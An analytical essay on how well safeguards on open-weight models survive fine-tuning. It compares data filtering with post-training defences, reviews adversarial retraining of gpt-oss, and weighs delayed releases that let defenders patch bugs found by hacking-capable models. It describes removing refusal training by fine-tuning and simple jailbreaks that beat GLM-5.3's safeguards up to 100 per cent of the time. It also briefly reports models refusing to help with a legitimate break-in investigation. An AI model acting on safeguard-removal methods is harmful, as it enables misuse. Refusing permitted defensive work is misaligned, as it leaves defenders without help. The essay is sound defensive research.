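Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 of these defences into two groups. Some are meant to stop harmful training from working, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Others let the training succeed but make it wreck the model's general ability, which leaves the attacker with a useless model.

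Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models, with three versions of the same attack, in 72 runs. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the scale that Hossain and colleagues used. Under the strongest version, the defended copies of Llama 3.1 scored within 0.013 of the undefended copy at the end. One defence was a partial exception, keeping harmfulness low throughout on one model. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, so the harmfulness score overstates the attacker's gain.

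A developer must settle on a defence before release and can't adjust it afterwards, while an attacker can study the weights and decide how much effort to spend. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test post-training defences, the best last only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Unlearning does no better, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples.

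Even a defence that lasted ten times as long might not cost an attacker much. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That much resistance would stop someone merely curious, but it is a poor reason to release a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

Some defences make the model much less capable. TAR, one of the few that made a measurable difference in the TamperBench tests, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But the protected model scored about 18 per cent on the general test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected version. Few people would choose to download such a model when the unprotected one is free.

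### Keeping the knowledge out

Nobody can extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Their filter first picked out documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". A small classifier then checked those documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier needed only 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document picked out in the first step, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

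O'Brien and colleagues used questions about related but fairly harmless biology to avoid working with dangerous information. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subjects. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences in the comparison. They saw no loss of general ability in tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

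Training on unrelated text didn't bring the missing knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the post-training defences. So a company that fine-tunes a filtered model for customer service, for example, will probably keep the protection without doing anything to preserve it.

The protection fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well if the prompt included the relevant abstract. A post-training defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

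How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows the subject may also search it better, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given also has a benefit, since a vaccine researcher can supply the papers it needs.

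O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. They expect finding or writing the training text to be a bigger obstacle. The research dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. This obstacle may be smaller for models trained on genetic data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research that improved some potentially dangerous abilities of Evo 2, a biological model, by training it on the virus genomes its developers had excluded.

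Whatever resources it takes to remove a safeguard, only one person needs them, because that person can upload the retrained model for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. So making an attack require more resources protects the public only if the people who have those resources don't share the result.

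### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on document filtering, and in both the gains grew with model size. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a page about farming could lose a phrase about disease and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one 30th of the computation. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a leading unlearning method. The filter slightly weakened the model in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

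Rathi and Radford found that their token filter made refusal training more effective, despite the worry that a model may need to know about a danger in order to refuse to help with it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused ordinary questions hardly more often. But the model filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

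Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles it took to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. For models with about 1 billion weights, the results were:

| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
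|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, compared with three times for the smallest model, at 113 million weights. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 books, and every method failed within the amount of retraining Glarou and Jaggi tried.

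O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model withstood further training on 300 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's gave way after 0.10 million. The subjects, filters and model sizes differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical articles, which can improve partly because the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers. On medical exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one throughout the attack, though it ended level with the token-filtered one.

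Answers to questions are closer to what an attacker wants, so the result from O'Brien and colleagues is more relevant. Still, their models were well behind other open models of the same size, and most of the tests were multiple choice. The advantage of filtering over post-training defences looks fairly solid, since Rathi and Radford found it as well as O'Brien and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare the two directly, but their suppression during pretraining was much harder to undo than unlearning added afterwards. It is much harder to say how much protection filtering would give a model with a trillion weights, such as Mistral Large 4.

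### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

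They then tried to improve the model's dangerous skills. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions. They compared its results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

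The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. Training on hacking exercises made little difference. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

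OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Retraining gpt-oss was a much better test than counting how often the unmodified model refuses, and other developers should copy it. The test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. It may also have understated what gpt-oss could do, since they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and attackers will have better ones in later years.

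Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of comparing a new model with existing ones. If every developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, open-weight models can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit on how dangerous a model can be.

The study also suggests that weak filtering can leave much of a model's knowledge intact. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Perhaps the remaining half was enough to teach most of the same facts. A developer's statement that it filtered its data means little unless the developer also reports what it removed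 and what the model can still do.

### Which repairs last

| Problem | Repair before release | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that harms the operator | Further training | Operators want to keep it, but ordinary fine-tuning might weaken it |
| A jailbreak | More refusal training | Anyone willing to retrain the model can remove it cheaply |
| Specialist knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses | Filtering the data before pretraining | It resists far more retraining, but not a user who supplies the information |
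| Offensive text | Filtering or refusal training | Neither is reliable |
| Hacking skills | No durable repair without a large loss of programming ability | Not applicable |

Filtering training data works better for specialist knowledge than for offensive text, as Bengio and colleagues also found in their review. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can learn precise scientific facts only from a small share of documents, but doesn't need any particular fact to produce offensive text. Some models trained without toxic text have even been easier to prompt into producing it.

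The most durable fix has to be made before pretraining, so a preview of the trained model comes too late for it. If testers find dangerous knowledge during the preview, the developer can retrain from scratch, keep the weights private, or add refusals, which won't survive modification. Keeping the testers' report secret for 90 days wouldn't help, because few developers could retrain a large model in that time. The useful time to consult specialists about dangerous knowledge is before training starts, when they can say which subjects to leave out of the training data.

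### Why hacking skills are hard to filter out

Data filtering is most practical when few documents teach the unwanted skill and few customers need it, and hacking meets neither condition. Finding the sudo bug requires understanding the order in which the program reads settings and checks permissions, and so does repairing it. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for data filtering. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding skills are highly valuable to legitimate users, so a developer that removed them would lose much of its market.

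A developer could leave attack code and hacking tutorials out of the training data and keep ordinary programming material. That might slow down a novice, but an attacker can usually supply much of what is missing by pasting the target program and public descriptions of similar bugs into the prompt. The filtered biology models failed when the missing information was supplied this way.

Models also learn to program by practice, which filtering pretraining text doesn't affect. Mistral, for example, credits reinforcement learning for Large 4's improvement in programming during the preview. A developer could choose practice tasks that don't involve attacks, but the skills would still carry over to them. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too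 soon. Developers want to correct all of these for ordinary customers, but each correction would also make the model better at hacking.

Refusals add little protection in cybersecurity. The released version of gpt-oss never refused a request in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In August 2025, general weaknesses still limited open-weight models. By October 2026, Mistral Large 4 could reproduce and patch about four in five of the real software bugs in one test. Its developer can't remove that ability without also taking it from defenders, but the software's maintainers can fix the bugs.

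## Giving defenders time to fix their own software before a model is released

Those maintainers have to find the bugs before attackers do, and a developer can help by letting them use the model first. The developer withholds the model from the public until maintainers have fixed much of what it can find, whereas the usual embargo keeps a bug secret until there is a patch. The patches go to browsers, operating systems and servers, which already have ways of receiving them, so nobody has to correct copies of the model.

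### How the reversed embargo works

1. The developer tests a new model, finds that it is unusually good at hacking, and postpones the general release.
2. It lets selected defenders use the model through a service that it controls, without giving them the weights.
3. The defenders search their own code. The developer may also search open-source code that many others rely on.
4. People check the findings, discard the false ones and report the rest privately to the maintainers.
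5. The maintainers publish patches, and users install them.
6. The developer releases the model.

Each bug still goes through an ordinary embargo in steps 4 and 5. Only the weights and the unfixed bugs have to stay secret, so the model's existence and capabilities can be public.

However, the developer can't fully control when the head start ends, because it ends once attackers have a similarly capable model, whoever releases it. Some bugs will always remain at that point, so the best measure of success is how many serious bugs in widely used software people have patched by then.

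### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. About 50 organisations got access at first. According to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

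The partners made fast progress on their own software. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

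Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and those were repaired much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the May figures to Openwall's public list. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave newer figures when Anthropic's project was nearly five months old.

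| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Around the start of September |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | About 2,500 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 on the dashboard, 202 in the detailed ledger |

Checking is slow because people at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. By May they had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were both real and serious.

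Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allows, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers have too much work. The first reason should no longer have applied by September. Even if all 245 reports that Anthropic has withdrawn dated from May, 1,351 older reports would remain, and the dashboard showed only 421 patches for old and new reports together.

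Companies that repair their own code are much faster because they don't need to persuade a volunteer that a bug is real or wait until the volunteer has time to fix it. Anthropic says its business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Critics doubt some of the figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the data fishy and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details. Garrity notes that the ledger contains more withdrawn reports than fixed bugs, and questions Anthropic's claim that over 91 per cent of findings are real. Comparing withdrawals with fixes is weak evidence, since withdrawing a report takes much less work than fixing a bug. Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Of the bugs that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent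 serious, while the maintainers called only 51.3 per cent serious.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched bugs, but it could publish much more without endangering anyone. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) suggests publishing anonymous totals by type of flaw and programming language, along with how maintainers responded. As of June, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its dashboard.

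### Daybreak, Athena and the American review period

OpenAI's Daybreak also gives defenders early access to advanced models, and Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, has a related project called Athena. Neither has a public record as detailed as Anthropic's, so it's hard to say whether they get bugs fixed any faster.

A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day government review before a model's release. By Anthropic's figures, a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, so 30 days could be enough to fix a bug found early in the review, but would leave users little time to install the patch. The review helps maintainers only if someone spends the month looking for bugs and reporting them, rather than just judging whether the model is dangerous. Because the review is voluntary, it is unlikely to delay a Chinese developer that wants to publish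 its weights.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

An open-weight developer can complete every step of a reversed embargo before releasing the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, tried this in August 2026, two months before Mistral gave vetted partners early access to Large 4.

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners could use it in controlled settings, and open-source maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai also opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had already found, including some in the Linux kernel.

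The two-week delay was only about as long as it takes to patch one serious bug after someone has checked and reported it, so any bug the partners found in the second week was probably still unpatched on release day.

The partners may not have had even two weeks of exclusive access to the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article written before the weights were released, lists the model as already available through Z.ai's paid subscriptions and API. If attackers could also subscribe, Z.ai could at least watch for them and close their accounts.

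Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking skill grew faster than the company expected during post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building attacks. Developers therefore need to test for hacking skill throughout post-training, while there is still time to arrange a longer head start for defenders. Holding back a new checkpoint also gives less protection when its base is public, because a well-funded attacker could try similar training on the older checkpoint.

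Defenders need a longer head start before an open-weight release than before a closed one, because they have less protection afterwards. About two months after starting Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that make it harder to use against remaining bugs. Z.ai, which develops the open-weight model GLM-5.3, delayed its release for about a quarter as long. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits the evidence that safeguards on downloaded models are easy to remove.

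Z.ai may also find it harder to recruit partners. An American bank might hesitate to send private code to a service run by a Chinese company, and giving the bank the weights early would risk a leak. This matters less for open-source software, since Z.ai can scan public code without needing anyone's trust.

### Whether four to seven months is enough

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. It compares the two on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these networks had about 20 machines, and the full 32-step attack on it would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

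On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. AISI is less confident in the network results because it has fewer such tests and a model can stall for reasons unrelated to hacking ability. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of whether they could break into a well-guarded company.

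CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

The lag is longer for some skills than for others. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on building attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did far worse than the best American models. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

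AISI warned that it could not tell from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 partly matched it 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Fable 5. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test used for Kimi K3, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0 per cent for Fable 5. Defenders therefore had a little over four months before an open-weight model could find bugs about as well as closed models, and perhaps longer before one could match them at building attacks.

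Several of the periods that matter are much shorter than this lag, but not all of them.

| Period | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Patching a serious bug that Mythos Preview found | 2 weeks |
| Z.ai's delay before releasing weights | 2 weeks |
| From a fix in Firefox's public code to a Firefox release | 19 days |
| US government review | 30 days |
| Anthropic's limit before it publishes an unpatched bug | 90 days |
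| Open-weight models' lag in hacking skill | 4 to 7 months |
| Repairing flaws in large organisations' systems | Many weeks or months |

The Firefox figure is a median from Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which calls Firefox close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. For a serious Firefox bug, two weeks of patching and 19 days of waiting total 33 days, well within even a four-month lag. A company that takes months to install updates could need the whole lag to fix a single bug.

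The number of bugs is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. The patch count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 97 to 421 in about 15 weeks, or roughly 22 a week. At that rate, maintainers would patch about 370 bugs in four months and 660 in seven. Anthropic expected its scans up to May alone to have found nearly 3,900 serious bugs in open-source code.

This probably understates what maintainers could do, because the dashboard misses unannounced fixes and Anthropic reported bugs slowly. Other evidence suggests that patching is getting faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. Anthropic's count also includes bugs in obscure projects, which could be left until last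 with little harm.

Most defenders also had less time than the full lag, which AISI counts from the closed model's release. Only Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview in April. Everyone else had to wait for a bug report, use a weaker model, or start when Fable 5 came out in June.

### Patches that show attackers where to look

A successful head start produces many patches, and attackers can learn from each one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could do this, using security fixes that Mozilla had put in Firefox's public code but not yet sent to users. Within 48 hours, and in one case only 12, the model built a web page that read a file from any visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker.

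The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but they also spent over $100,000 on experiments and a realistic test environment. Few such attackers could afford that, though someone who had done the work once could reuse it. The same approach failed against Chrome after similar spending.

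Reading the patch was often not enough to build an attack, because attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. Fixing it earlier would have blocked several of the attacks, so a head start for defenders can be valuable even if many other bugs remain.

An open-weight developer should therefore set a release date that allows time for installing fixes as well as writing them. If a fix is public but not yet installed when the weights are released, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw and the model to exploit it. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would be a large change for Linux kernel developers, who usually work on fixes in public.

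KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Organisations that can do this need less time from the developer before a model is released.

### What attackers have done with open-weight models

Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the danger had been exaggerated. Lambert wrote that if somebody had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden collapse. When Lambert wrote this, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign that much had changed.

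A run of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works, but also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attacker, for example, would still have to get people to visit the web page.

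Lambert was right that GLM-5.3 did not cause a sudden disaster, but this is little evidence of what would have happened if it had been released in April. By the time it came out, Glasswing's partners had been repairing their software for more than four months. If their work helped, attackers would have found more to exploit in April. A month after release was also too soon to judge, since criminals need time to build tools around a new model.

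Clearer evidence of misuse had emerged by late November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The increase began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the NCSC's account does not name a model or include the number of attacks that used an open-weight one.

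None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new, and the NCSC believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An early search for unknown bugs would therefore have done little to stop this wave. The victims needed to install existing patches, remove forgotten passwords and keys, and close systems that should not have been open to the internet. A head start is more useful against the next stage, when attackers use these models to find unreported bugs.

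### Who gets the head start

Early access favours organisations that the developer already knows. Anthropic's first 50 partners build or maintain much of the world's essential software, so their fixes protect many people outside Glasswing. But a small software company could not use Mythos Preview to check its product, even if a hospital depended on it.

Developers could reduce this unfairness by offering scans to people who don't qualify for direct access, as Z.ai did for open-source maintainers. A scanning service is safer than handing over the model because the developer can check that the person asking maintains the code.

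More scans are little help to a maintainer who can't keep up with existing reports. In April, before most of Anthropic's reports had arrived, Stanley described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams". Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Atlantic Council notes that reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have doubled in a year.

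Reporting bugs more slowly is risky because other people may find them in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 bugs that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them, but an attacker could have found them first.

It would be better to have more people who can make repairs. In March 2026, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with the reports. The Atlantic Council calls this a genuine start and wants other maintainer funds to get similar support. Developers can also send a proposed patch with each report. Maintainers would still have to check it, since a hurried patch can introduce a new vulnerability, as happened with Dirty Frag, but checking a patch is often quicker than writing one from scratch. Sending the most serious bugs first would also help, provided severity ratings become more accurate.

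### Rivals, and defenders who need open weights

Delaying a release longer helps defenders only until someone else releases a similar model. Z.ai had a reasonable chance to wait in August, because GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking. In late October, Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and thought it might be better at hacking. If Z.ai had waited until then, defenders would have gained about two months. Waiting until February would have helped them little more, unless Moonshot had agreed to wait as well.

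A two-month delay would still have been worthwhile. At 22 patches a week, maintainers would have fixed nearly 200 more open-source bugs from Anthropic's reports alone, and many users would have had time to install the patches. Z.ai would have lost some publicity and perhaps some customers, but it could have kept selling access to the model.

Delay also hurts defenders who need open weights, such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models refused to help. Open-weight models are also cheaper, which matters to a company that wants to scan a large amount of code every night. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

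Many of these defenders could manage with a hosted model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, and Z.ai could offer vetted defenders the same on its own service while it held back the weights. That wouldn't suit an organisation that can't send its data to outsiders, or one that hasn't been vetted and needs to respond to a break-in immediately. Such organisations could use the previous open-weight model for a few more weeks, as Hugging Face did.
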